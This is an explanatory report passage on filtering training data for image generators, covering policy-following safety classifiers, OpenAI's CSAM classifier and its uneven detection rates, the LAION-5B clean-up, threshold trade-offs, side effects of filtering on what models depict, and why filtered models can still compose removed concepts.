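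Labelling the corpus took about 370 GPU-hours. At the same rate, applying a detailed policy to every image in a dataset of 5 billion would take about 233,000 GPU-hours.

ShieldGemma 2, a smaller model from Google with 4 billion parameters, has a narrower scope, covering only sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model of the same name, designed to follow whatever policy its user supplies. A separate language model first rewrites the user's definitions into a standard structure. SafeVision can then give either a label alone or a label with an explanation.

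Xu and colleagues compared SafeVision with other vision-language models on four sets of labelled images. The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly. InternVL2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o are general-purpose models, and newer models have since outperformed both. LlamaGuard-3 is Meta's safety classifier.

| Model | VisionHarm-T | VisionHarm-C | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard's dataset |
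|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision-8B | 92.0 | 91.3 | 71.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 72.7 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 68.8 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 53.4 | 75.1 | 64.3 | 46.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-11B | 28.4 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 |

SafeVision's two best results come from datasets that its own developers made. To build VisionHarm-T, they took possibly harmful images from a large web collection, gave four vision-language models the definition of a category, and kept an image only if all four placed it in that category. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it throws out the borderline images, which a vague policy makes hard to label. On UnsafeBench, which another group assembled, SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 1.1.

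VisionHarm-C is a better test in one respect, because people labelled all 2,863 of its images. Its 15 categories include "shocking", "grotesque" and "sexy", and more than 300 images have several labels. SafeVision's score of 91.3% suggests that a model can learn to apply one team's understanding of these words quite well, though another team might have applied them differently.

The policy changed during SafeVision's training. After each round, GPT-4o examined the images that SafeVision had misclassified. If an image showed a kind of content that the policy didn't define, GPT-4o updated the policy, and the researchers used the new definitions to clean the dataset for the next round. This is an efficient way to find gaps in a policy, but a language model drafted some of the rules, so a company that worked this way would need someone to check whether it agreed with those rules.

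#### What happens when the policy changes

Xu and colleagues tested whether SafeVision could follow unfamiliar rules by giving it definitions of eight new categories: alcohol, bloody images, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Each definition came with four examples described in words. The larger version of SafeVision performed about as well as GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, and much better than LlavaGuard and LlamaGuard-3, which followed the new policies poorly.

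Guns and cocaine make the test somewhat easier, because SafeVision's training data already had a category for weapons and substance abuse that seems to include them. Gambling and cults are more convincing tests. The smaller version of SafeVision, with 2 billion parameters, often kept using the categories from its training even when given the new definitions. The larger version improved as the researchers added up to four examples, then got worse with more.

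LlavaGuard also scored zero on two outside datasets, one of weapons and one of self-harm, although its own taxonomy includes both subjects. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which they say makes it generalise badly. A score of exactly zero might also come from a mismatch between LlavaGuard's definitions and those of the datasets. In either case, a developer who edits the policy text can't assume that the classifier will apply the new wording correctly, and has to test it again on images that people have labelled under that wording.

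OpenAI also uses models that reason about written policies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the company's internal Safety Reasoner lets it update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but each decision takes more computation and time. The monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a model of this general kind that accepts images. In the test mentioned above, it caught 87.3% of the violating images, and 76.9% in the generator's "thinking" mode, which produced fewer violations to begin with.

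Another model, the grader, decided which images counted as violations by a consensus of ten judgements. Repeating the judgement reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time or a definition people would dispute. The 87.3% therefore measures how often the monitor agreed with the grader, and is only indirect evidence of how often people would agree with either.

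### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM. It was the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes free moderation software, was a launch partner and had long campaigned for such disclosures.

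Companies usually find known CSAM by hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of images investigators have already identified. This doesn't work for new images, including newly generated ones, so companies also need classifiers. The data to build them is hard to get because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases to train and evaluate a classifier. The card defines the classifier's categories and reports its performance on photographs and AI-generated images. The classifier also indicates separately whether the material may be AI-generated.

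#### Precision

The card describes the trade-off between recall, another name for the detection rate, and precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are CSAM. If *π* is the share of all images that are CSAM, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the images are abusive. On a website where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads would include 100 abusive images. The classifier would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless images, so its precision would be about 8%. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains this difference between test sets and real traffic, which matters to anyone deciding how many reviewers to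 hire.

Most published results on real uploads are comparisons. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images to find 100 abusive ones, the new one would flag 520, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. That fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison doesn't give either tool's actual precision.

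Three companies that tried the classifier early reported figures. At fal, which runs image generators for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Some of the other 28% could have been material already known to investigators rather than mistakes. At invideo AI, a quarter of the flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may decide not to ban someone even when a flag is correct. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first figure is close to a precision, the second is an enforcement rate and the third is a detection rate, so they can't be ranked against each other.

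#### Unequal detection rates

The most worrying result is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). At those rates, it would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images of Black children, roughly two and a half to four times the 97 to 155 it would miss for the other groups.

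Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this holds only if the test set resembles real cases. They also note that American racial categories don't measure how people look, which makes the cause harder to find. Nobody can say whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish comparable figures. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on the youngest children, according to the card, and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

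The labels are much less reliable for some children than for others, even though the concept is comparatively well defined and the developer had access to real case data. An average detection rate would not have shown this difference.

### How often labellers disagree

Friedrich and colleagues directly measured how much the labels depend on the choice of classifier. Their corpus consisted of 7.94 million images from other generators, such as Flux and Midjourney. Besides LlavaGuard, they ran three more classifiers on every image: ShieldGemma 2, LlamaGuard-3 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, a small filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.

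LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 images, or 1.2% of the corpus. The researchers report that requiring all four classifiers to pass an image removed 14.7%, but that is a share of the 7.85 million images that LlavaGuard had already passed. The other three classifiers therefore removed another 1.15 million images, bringing the total to about 1.25 million, or 15.7% of the corpus. A developer who deleted everything that any of the four flagged would delete 13 times as many images as one who used LlavaGuard alone.

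LlamaGuard-3 was responsible for most of the difference, but it is not simply stricter than LlavaGuard. If it were, it would have flagged nearly everything that LlavaGuard did, and the last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows that it didn't.

| Classifier | Share of corpus flagged | Share of LlavaGuard's flagged images that it also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 100% |
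| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | About 45% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | About 30% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | About 35% |

Each of the other classifiers flagged fewer than half of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. ShieldGemma 2 passed 98.8% of the images that LlavaGuard passed, which makes overall agreement look much higher, but nearly all of those images were harmless ones that any classifier would pass.

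Which classifier is strictest also depends on the images. When the researchers tested a model they had trained on images LlavaGuard labeled "safe", ShieldGemma 2 flagged 19.3% of the model's output as unsafe, the most of the four classifiers. LlamaGuard-3, which had flagged by far the most training images, flagged only 9.2% of the output. A developer therefore can't simply choose the strictest classifier.

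The four classifiers agreed that most real photographs were acceptable, but they rarely agreed on which ones to flag. At least one classifier flagged 6.1% of 1.5 million photographs from the web, compared with 15.7% of the synthetic corpus. The classifiers' separate rates for the photographs (0.94%, 1.18%, 1.07% and 3.38%) add up to 6.57%, barely more than the combined 6.1%, so only one classifier flagged at least nine in ten of the flagged photographs.

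Ambiguous words explain only part of this. The classifiers cover different subjects, so one built to detect sexual content is not designed to flag the guns that LlavaGuard flags. They also use different thresholds, and all of them make mistakes. To isolate the effect of vague wording, researchers would have to give several equally capable labellers the same policy and compare their answers, then repeat the test with a more precise policy. A developer's choice of classifier and voting rule still has a large effect on which images are flagged. Of the images that LlavaGuard passed, at least one of the other three classifiers flagged 14.7%, at least two flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%.

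Replacing the classifiers with people wouldn't remove the disagreement. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a French film, *Les Amants*, was obscene. Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". The justices decided by six to three that the film was not obscene, but no opinion had the support of more than two of them. Obscenity is a legal test that differs from "sexually explicit", and nine judges are a small sample, but they had a single film, written arguments from both sides and months to think about it. A company that pays three people to label each image and takes the majority view will always get an answer, but it won't know which labels were unanimous unless it also records the votes.

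## Filtering the training dataset

Once a developer has chosen its labels, it can apply them to the training data and delete the images it flags. In practice, the developer chooses where to collect images, compares them with known illegal images, searches their captions, runs image classifiers, and trains the model on what remains. The steps that need less computation usually come first, so that the more demanding ones have fewer images to process.

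### Choosing where to collect images

Most large datasets start from the open web. The best-known public one is LAION-5B, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built with LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. They started with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and extracted links to images that had alt text, the short description a web page supplies for screen readers. They then used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, and dropped about 90% of some 50 billion images for scoring too low, which left 5.85 billion.

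This kind of filtering improves quality but does little to enforce a policy. A pornographic photograph with an accurate description passes easily.

A developer can also exclude whole websites. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, does not collect data from the dark web or adult websites, according to its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025. Such a rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge individual images. But people also post pornography and stolen intimate photographs on ordinary websites, which the rule does not exclude.

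LAION-5B consists of links, so each developer has to download the images itself, and some links stop working over time. When Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) downloaded CC3M, a Google collection of 3.3 million captioned web images, for *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, they could get only 68% of it. Two developers who start from the same list in different years therefore train on different sets of images, and checking one set doesn't fully cover the other.

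### Matching known illegal images

Hash matching finds only copies of images that investigators have already identified. An exact hash changes completely if someone resizes or recompresses the file, while a perceptual hash changes only slightly.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 images of suspected CSAM in LAION's database, as Fortune (2023) reported. LAION had run its own filters for illegal content before releasing the dataset, but these images got through. LAION withdrew LAION-5B immediately.

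The clean-up took eight months. LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and another 3,114 from David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report. It compared them with hashes it had computed from its own images in early 2023, so its staff never had to open an illegal picture. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched, about one in 2.6 million, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion pairs.

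LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only on material that those organisations had on their lists by July 2024, and the lists can miss a lot. In LAION's breakdown, the Canadian hashes produced 1,129 matches, the British ones 18 and Stanford's 1,714, with some overlap. The big Canadian and British lists therefore account for at most 1,147 links, and at least 1,089 matched only Stanford's hashes. Without the Stanford investigation, LAION would have left almost half of the links in place. The two big lists may have missed some of them because exact hashes don't match altered copies.

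LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links no longer worked by December 2023, but some of them may have worked in 2022, when developers were downloading images to train Stable Diffusion.

LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing private information about children. These pictures were lawful, so no list of abuse images would have included them.

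Researchers still train on the cleaned dataset. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, uses its images. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel called for those models to be withdrawn, ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

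### Searching captions

Searching text is fast enough for a developer to check billions of captions for chosen words. Creţu and colleagues measured how well this finds images of children, using 10,000 CC3M images of people that Kireev and colleagues had labelled by hand. Of the 1,675 images that showed a child, only 10.6% had "child" or "children" in the caption. A list of 556 terms, including misspellings, emojis and ages, raised the detection rate to 46%.

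Longer lists also produce more mistakes, especially if the program matches terms inside other words. Creţu and colleagues give the example of "brat", which occurs in "celebration".

A language model can use context that a word list ignores, but it can't detect a child whom the caption leaves out. When Kireev and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 only the captions, it missed more than half of the children. One caption described a whale washed up on a beach but not the child in the picture. The model also flagged a caption about a "baby bump", although the photograph showed no child. Creţu and colleagues raised its detection rate to 58.8% by asking a more detailed question.

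Checking captions can catch images that an image classifier misses. In Kireev and colleagues' test, Amazon's face-based age estimator missed 35.9% of the images of children, and almost a third of those could be identified from their captions alone. Captions can also contain harmful text. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found that removing images using LAION's classifier for sexual content, which analyzes only the image, left hateful and targeted text in the dataset.

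### Classifying the images

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered out graphic violence and sexual content with classifiers that it had built itself. OpenAI described the method in 2022. Its staff wrote a specification of each category and collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't. They then improved the classifier in two ways:

- To reduce false positives, they set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly everything, and people labelled the images it flagged. Most were harmless, so the classifier learned from its own false alarms.
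- To reduce misses, they trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images these versions tended to miss. They searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label those too.

Searching only the flagged images would never have found the kinds of image the classifier missed. Searching for similar images helps, but it has to start from a missed image that someone has already labelled, so an entirely unfamiliar kind of violence could still get through the filter.

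#### A benchmark of child detectors

Creţu and colleagues' comparison of more than 20 ways to detect children is the most thorough public test of filters for a single concept. Some methods estimate ages from faces, some use captions, and some use a vision-language model to judge whether the image contains a child. The table gives selected results on the 10,000 CC3M images. LLaVA-7B is a small open vision-language model.

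| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Child" or "children" in the caption | 10.6% | 0.3% | Under 0.001 |
| Any of 556 terms as a whole word in the caption | 46.0% | 6.7% | Under 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3 reading the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 7.3 |
| Amazon's face-based age estimator | 61.0% | 2.5% | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-7B looking at the image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 0.16 |
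| LLaVA-7B using image and caption | 89.8% | 13.0% | 0.17 |
| The same, plus any of the 556 terms anywhere in the caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 0.17 |

Age estimators need a visible face, so they miss children who have their backs turned or are far away, as well as many drawn children. Vision-language models handle such images better.

The last row shows the most sensitive filter that the researchers trained models with. (A version of LLaVA built on another language model reached 94.0% sensitivity, with 32.4% false positives, but took twice as long.) Compared with the row above it, the last row's filter caught about 69 more of the 1,675 children's images but wrongly flagged about 1,800 more of the other images, or roughly 26 for each additional children's image it caught.

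#### How many images remain

Creţu and colleagues used this filter on all of the CC3M images they had downloaded. About 41.9% of the 2,267,817 images contained people, 16.9% of those showed a child, and the filter missed 6.1% of the children:

$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 9{,}800$$

At least 9,800 images of children therefore stayed in the dataset. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out children in images where the person-detection software found nobody.

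The filter removed 27.2% of the dataset, or about 617,000 images. By the same estimates, only about 151,000 of these, or one in four, showed a child. The share of images in the dataset that showed a child fell from about 7.1% to 0.6%.

With a billion images and the same proportions, there would be about 71 million images of children, and the filter would miss 4.3 million:

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 4{,}300{,}000$$

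It would also delete about 205 million images without a child in them. A larger dataset contains more images of every kind, so if the detection rate stays the same, the number of unwanted images that the filter misses grows in proportion.

The filter's detection rate may differ on other datasets. On LAION-Face, a collection of web images with faces, it detected only 87.3% of the images of children. The researchers estimate that it left 518,776 of these among 34.3 million images.

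#### Time and cost

The most sensitive method on the LAION-Face sample combined Amazon's age estimator with DeepSeek-V3. It detected 92.4% of the images of children, with a false positive rate of 13.3%, but took 7.5 seconds per image. Creţu and colleagues estimated that labeling the whole collection this way would cost $23,400 and chose a cheaper filter instead.

At the same average price, labelling a billion images would cost about $680,000. The cheaper filter took nine days on eight GPUs. For a billion images, it would need about 50,000 GPU-hours, on the scale of the original training of Stable Diffusion 1.x. A large company could pay for either method, but a small developer might spend as much on removing one concept as on training the model.

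### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer decides how high it has to be before the program deletes an image. Kireev and colleagues tested different thresholds for Amazon's age estimator, which gives a range of possible ages for each face. At first they flagged an image if the lower end of any face's range was under 18. When they raised that age limit, they flagged more images of children and more images of adults.

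The table applies their measured rates to a million images of people, 169,000 of which show a child.

| Setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Children's images missed | Other images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 18 | 64.1% | 5.1% | 60,700 | 42,400 |
| Higher limit | 74.9% | About 28% | 42,400 | 233,000 |
| Highest useful limit | 84.5% | 72.1% | 26,200 | 599,000 |

The first increase deletes about 10 other images for each additional image of a child it detects, and the second deletes about 23. Detection cannot exceed 84.5% at any limit, because the software finds no face in the other 15.5% of images of children.

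The best setting depends on how the developer values the two mistakes. Let *a* be the harm from leaving in one image that depicts the concept, and *b* the loss from deleting one that doesn't. If *π* is the share of images depicting the concept, and *d(t)* and *f(t)* are the detection and false positive rates at threshold *t*, the developer wants to minimise

$$C(t) = a\,\pi\,(1-d(t)) + b\,(1-\pi)\,f(t)$$

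In the example, the first increase is worthwhile if a missed image is more than 10 times as bad as a wrongly deleted one, and the second if it is more than 23 times as bad. OpenAI chose a strict setting for DALL·E 2 and removed about 5% of its training data. Most of the deleted images did not violate its content policy.

#### Why a vague category has no right threshold

The formula assumes that everyone agrees on which images depict the concept. This is nearly true when the concept is children. Two people labelled all 10,000 of Kireev and colleagues' images by apparent age. After discussing the images they had labelled differently, they still disagreed on only 63.

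Suppose instead that the category is "shocking" and a classifier flags 30 of 100 images. Anna considers 20 of the 100 shocking, and the classifier flagged 18 of them. By her labels, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 15%, so she might want it to flag less. Ben considers those 20 and another 20 shocking, and the classifier flagged 28 of his 40. By his labels, its detection rate is 70% and its false positive rate is about 3%, so he might want it to flag more. More testing can't settle which of them is right, because *d* and *f* have no definite values until somebody decides whose labels to use.

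LAION-5B is an example of this uncertainty. Its creators gave every image an unsafe-content score between 0 and 1, meant to indicate pornographic or sexualised content, and left users to decide what to remove. Users and LAION itself have since chosen very different thresholds for this score, where a lower threshold removes more images.

| Images removed | Where |
|---|---|
| Score above 0.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
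| Score above 0.45 | The safer version of Re-LAION-5B |
| Score of 0.5 or more | LAION's recommendation for LAION-5B |
| Score above 0.95, if the text also contains suspicious keywords | The less filtered version of Re-LAION-5B |
| Score above 0.98 | The last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 2.1 |

For one version of Re-LAION-5B, the rule that used keywords removed 65 million images, or 1.1% of the original dataset. For the other, the threshold of 0.45 removed 176 million, or 3.0%.

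Schuhmann and colleagues published error rates for an earlier classifier, which caught 96.45% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. They measured these rates on a test set in which three of the five categories were sexual. The final classifier flagged only 3% of LAION-5B, so the 7.96% rate can't apply to its performance on that dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that automated filters were "far from perfect" and advised against using LAION-5B as it was for any commercial product.

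The score was more informative for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION reports that the vast majority of the CSAM matches scored above 0.99, and it chose 0.95 as the threshold because that was the lowest score among them. This isn't quite consistent with its clean-up log, in which 92 images from Stanford's list scored below 0.95. Still, even the lenient threshold of 0.98 would have removed most of the abuse images identified in the dataset.

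### Training on the filtered data

Deleting images from a training dataset affects only models trained without them. A developer that has already started training may have to start again, but deleting the images beforehand requires no extra training.

OpenAI gave this as its reason for filtering strictly. A developer can always teach a model something new by fine-tuning it on more data, but making it forget something is much harder. It is therefore safer to begin with a strict filter and relax it later than to do the reverse. (The ease of adding things back also helps anyone who wants to undo the filter on an open-weight model.)

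Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, with its training data filtered at the threshold of 0.1. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, told users that it had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography, and that it chose to block pornography (Fortune, 2022). Creţu and colleagues later described the same choice between component concepts, but chose to block children.

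Users complained about the new model, and within weeks Stability AI relaxed the filter. The post *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives, and that the updated model drew better anatomy and hands. Stability AI made the update by continuing to train version 2.0, for 55,000 steps at the filter's old threshold and another 155,000 at 0.98, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*.

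The company announced both changes together, so the longer training may account for some of the improvement, but the strict filter had plausibly done damage. A classifier for sexual content is likely to score pictures of beachwear, sport and dance higher than landscapes, and a threshold of 0.1 removes images even when their scores are low. Pictures of beachwear, sport and dance are also the ones from which a model could learn what a body looks like.

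### Which lawful images disappear

OpenAI found a similar problem when it tested its filters by training two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

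The company then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested this might be because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often, because the classifiers themselves were biased, or both.

These percentages seem too small to explain the result for chief executives. If a dataset started with equal numbers of each word, the share of "woman" would fall only from 50% to about 48%. Either the filter removed pictures of women more often in some categories than in others, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance. Either way, a count over the whole dataset would understate the effect on a particular request.

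#### Reweighting

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. In its example, a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images, so counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI mixed equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each image *x* came from. The weight is the ratio of the two probabilities:

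$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

A dog image in the mixture has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, so its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat image has a weight of 0.75, so each dog image counts twice as much as each cat image.

OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier to weight the images that passed the filter. A classifier that had learned exactly which images the filter removes would give all the remaining images the same weight, which would correct nothing. A weak one recognises only broad types of image, such as pictures of dogs, and can detect that the filter has made them rarer.

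After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can't replace images that the filter has deleted. It can count the remaining images of breastfeeding more heavily, if there are any, but this doesn't give the model new examples to learn from.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the filters instead. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, who were over-represented in the sexual images that the earlier filters removed. OpenAI could do this partly because ChatGPT refuses some requests before they reach the image model. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such a check, so it has more reason to keep a strict filter and accept the bias.

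Filters meant only to improve quality also remove data about some groups more than others. When researchers applied CLIP filtering to CommonPool, another large collection of web images, it excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It was also more likely to keep data from Western countries. A policy filter applied afterwards therefore starts with an already skewed dataset.

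#### "Mother", "woman" and "playground"

Filtering children out of the training data also affects other subjects that often appear with them. Creţu and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of CC3M and LAION-Face. They then generated 50 images from each model for each of the words "mother", "woman" and "playground", and had people rate the images.

Both filtered models produced mothers who looked older. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) adds that the unfiltered models often showed a mother with a baby, and the babies disappeared after filtering. The filtered LAION-Face model's images of "mother" and "woman" also looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

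Filtering made it harder to generate a playground with the LAION-Face model but not with the CC3M model. According to the researchers, the filter removed most of the playground images from LAION-Face because every image in that dataset contains a face, and a face in a playground usually belongs to a child. More than half of the CC3M images contain no people, so enough images of empty playgrounds probably remained.

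False positives caused only some of these effects. The researchers also trained models with filters that made fewer mistakes. For LAION-Face, searching the captions only for whole words reduced the false positive rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, while detection fell by just 1.2 percentage points. This filter seems clearly better, and with it mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings. But on CC3M, the more precise filter led to fewer playgrounds and made mothers look more like paintings. Even a perfect filter would remove every photograph of a mother holding her baby, because each one shows a child.

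A standard quality score, which compares generated images with real ones across many subjects, changed significantly in only two of the comparisons. A developer that checked only this score could easily miss the change in how the model depicts mothers. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to generate again, since more pictures of them would survive the filter. They don't expect larger datasets to correct the depiction of mothers, because the filter would still remove pictures of some kinds of mothers more often than others.

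#### Removing duplicates

One form of filtering for DALL·E 2, removing near-duplicate images, had no apparent downside. OpenAI's earlier models sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, which matters for privacy and copyright. When the company generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data, it found a few hundred copies, all of pictures with many near-duplicates in the dataset. It removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and retrained the model. The new model reproduced none of the training images in the same test, and people slightly preferred its output.

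The method found 97% of duplicate pairs in a trial, a rate not much higher than that of the best child detector. It probably worked so well because the model copied only images it had seen many times, so a few missed duplicates did little harm. A model may need far fewer examples to learn a general concept such as "child".

### What developers have reported since 2025

Stability AI's transparency report describes most of the steps above. The company trains its image models on data from open datasets and public websites, which it filters with its own and open-source classifiers for sexual content. It has also compared "a subset" of its current training data with hash lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and found no CSAM. This result is welcome but limited evidence, because LAION found only one match for every 2.6 million links, so a small subset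 could easily contain none even if the full dataset contained hundreds.

Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) recommends that developers combine hash matching with a classifier for unknown CSAM, have people review what the classifier flags, and report confirmed cases. It also recommends separating images of children from adult sexual material. Thorn also sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow similar recommendations from Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human.

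Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support such measures without disclosing which ones they use or how well they work. To assess a filter, outsiders would need to know at least how each filtered concept is defined, the threshold, the detection rate on human-labelled images, and the share of data removed. In 2022, OpenAI reported the share removed and the effect on particular words, and LAION publishes its thresholds with the dataset. In its checklist, Thorn asks for open documentation of training data "especially for open source models".

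## What a model trained on filtered data can still generate

A text-to-image model can often draw things that none of its training images show. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for animals in unusual colours. It drew lizards and goldfish in the requested colours, because it could combine an animal from some images with a colour from others. It changed the background or the lighting instead when asked for pandas, probably because its training images didn't show pandas in different colours.

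Image-generation models can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data, an ability researchers call composition. A developer can therefore delete every prohibited image from a dataset and still train a model that generates such images, if the remaining data shows their parts.

### How models learn to combine concepts

Okawa and colleagues studied how models combine concepts, using small models and very simple pictures. Each picture showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. They trained a model on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one respect. The model also learned to generate the other four. It mastered the three that differ from a training example in one respect after about 20 passes through the data, and the small blue triangle, which differs in at least two, after about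 40.

To draw a small blue triangle, a model has to get the size, colour and shape right, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the three chances. If each is 50%, the model succeeds 12.5% of the time, and if each is 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time. The ability to combine concepts can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though the model has improved steadily at each part. Developers therefore have a reason to filter one part of a prohibited image out of the training data, since a model that draws one part badly will usually fail at the whole image.

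In a newer experiment, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many pairings of colour and shape the images included. More pairings helped the models generate pairings they had not seen, but more images of the same pairings did not. The models got about 40% of unseen pairings right when each shape appeared in only two colours, and all of them right when each shape appeared in six or more.

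The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Some combinations, such as a given number of a given shape, also stayed difficult however many pairings the data included.

Geometric shapes are very different from photographs, and Sethi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to both. If they do, removing a combination from the training data is a weak defence, and completely removing one of its parts is a much stronger one. Web datasets show people in many different clothes, poses and places, and that kind of variety helped the small models combine things.

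### How few examples are enough

Filters miss some images, so it matters how many a model needs to learn something. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, about 10 pictures of large blue circles among thousands of other pictures were enough for the model to learn to change colours. Learning to change shapes took more pictures, and the model could do it only above a threshold number. The researchers conclude that a filter doesn't have to be perfect if it leaves fewer examples than this threshold.

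Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images of a person or art style a model needs before it can imitate them. They counted how often hundreds of celebrities, politicians and art styles appeared in the training data of three versions of Stable Diffusion, generated 1,000 images of each, and looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped. That count was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and the subject. The researchers compared different people instead of retraining the model with more pictures of one person, so their method assumes that all faces are about equally easy to learn.

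A threshold that low would require a very accurate filter. The CC3M dataset that Creţu and colleagues filtered contained about 160,000 images of children. To leave only 600, a filter would have to catch 99.6% of them, and theirs caught 93.9%. In a dataset of a billion images with the same proportion of children, it would have to catch 99.999%. But "child" is a much broader concept than one person's face, so a model might need more examples to learn it. It might also need fewer, because pictures of adults already teach it most of what a human body looks like.

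### Choosing which part to remove

To prevent CSAM, Stability AI removed sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, while Creţu and colleagues removed images of children from theirs. Stability AI's filtering didn't fully work even for adult content, since later studies found that the 2.x models could still generate sexually explicit images.

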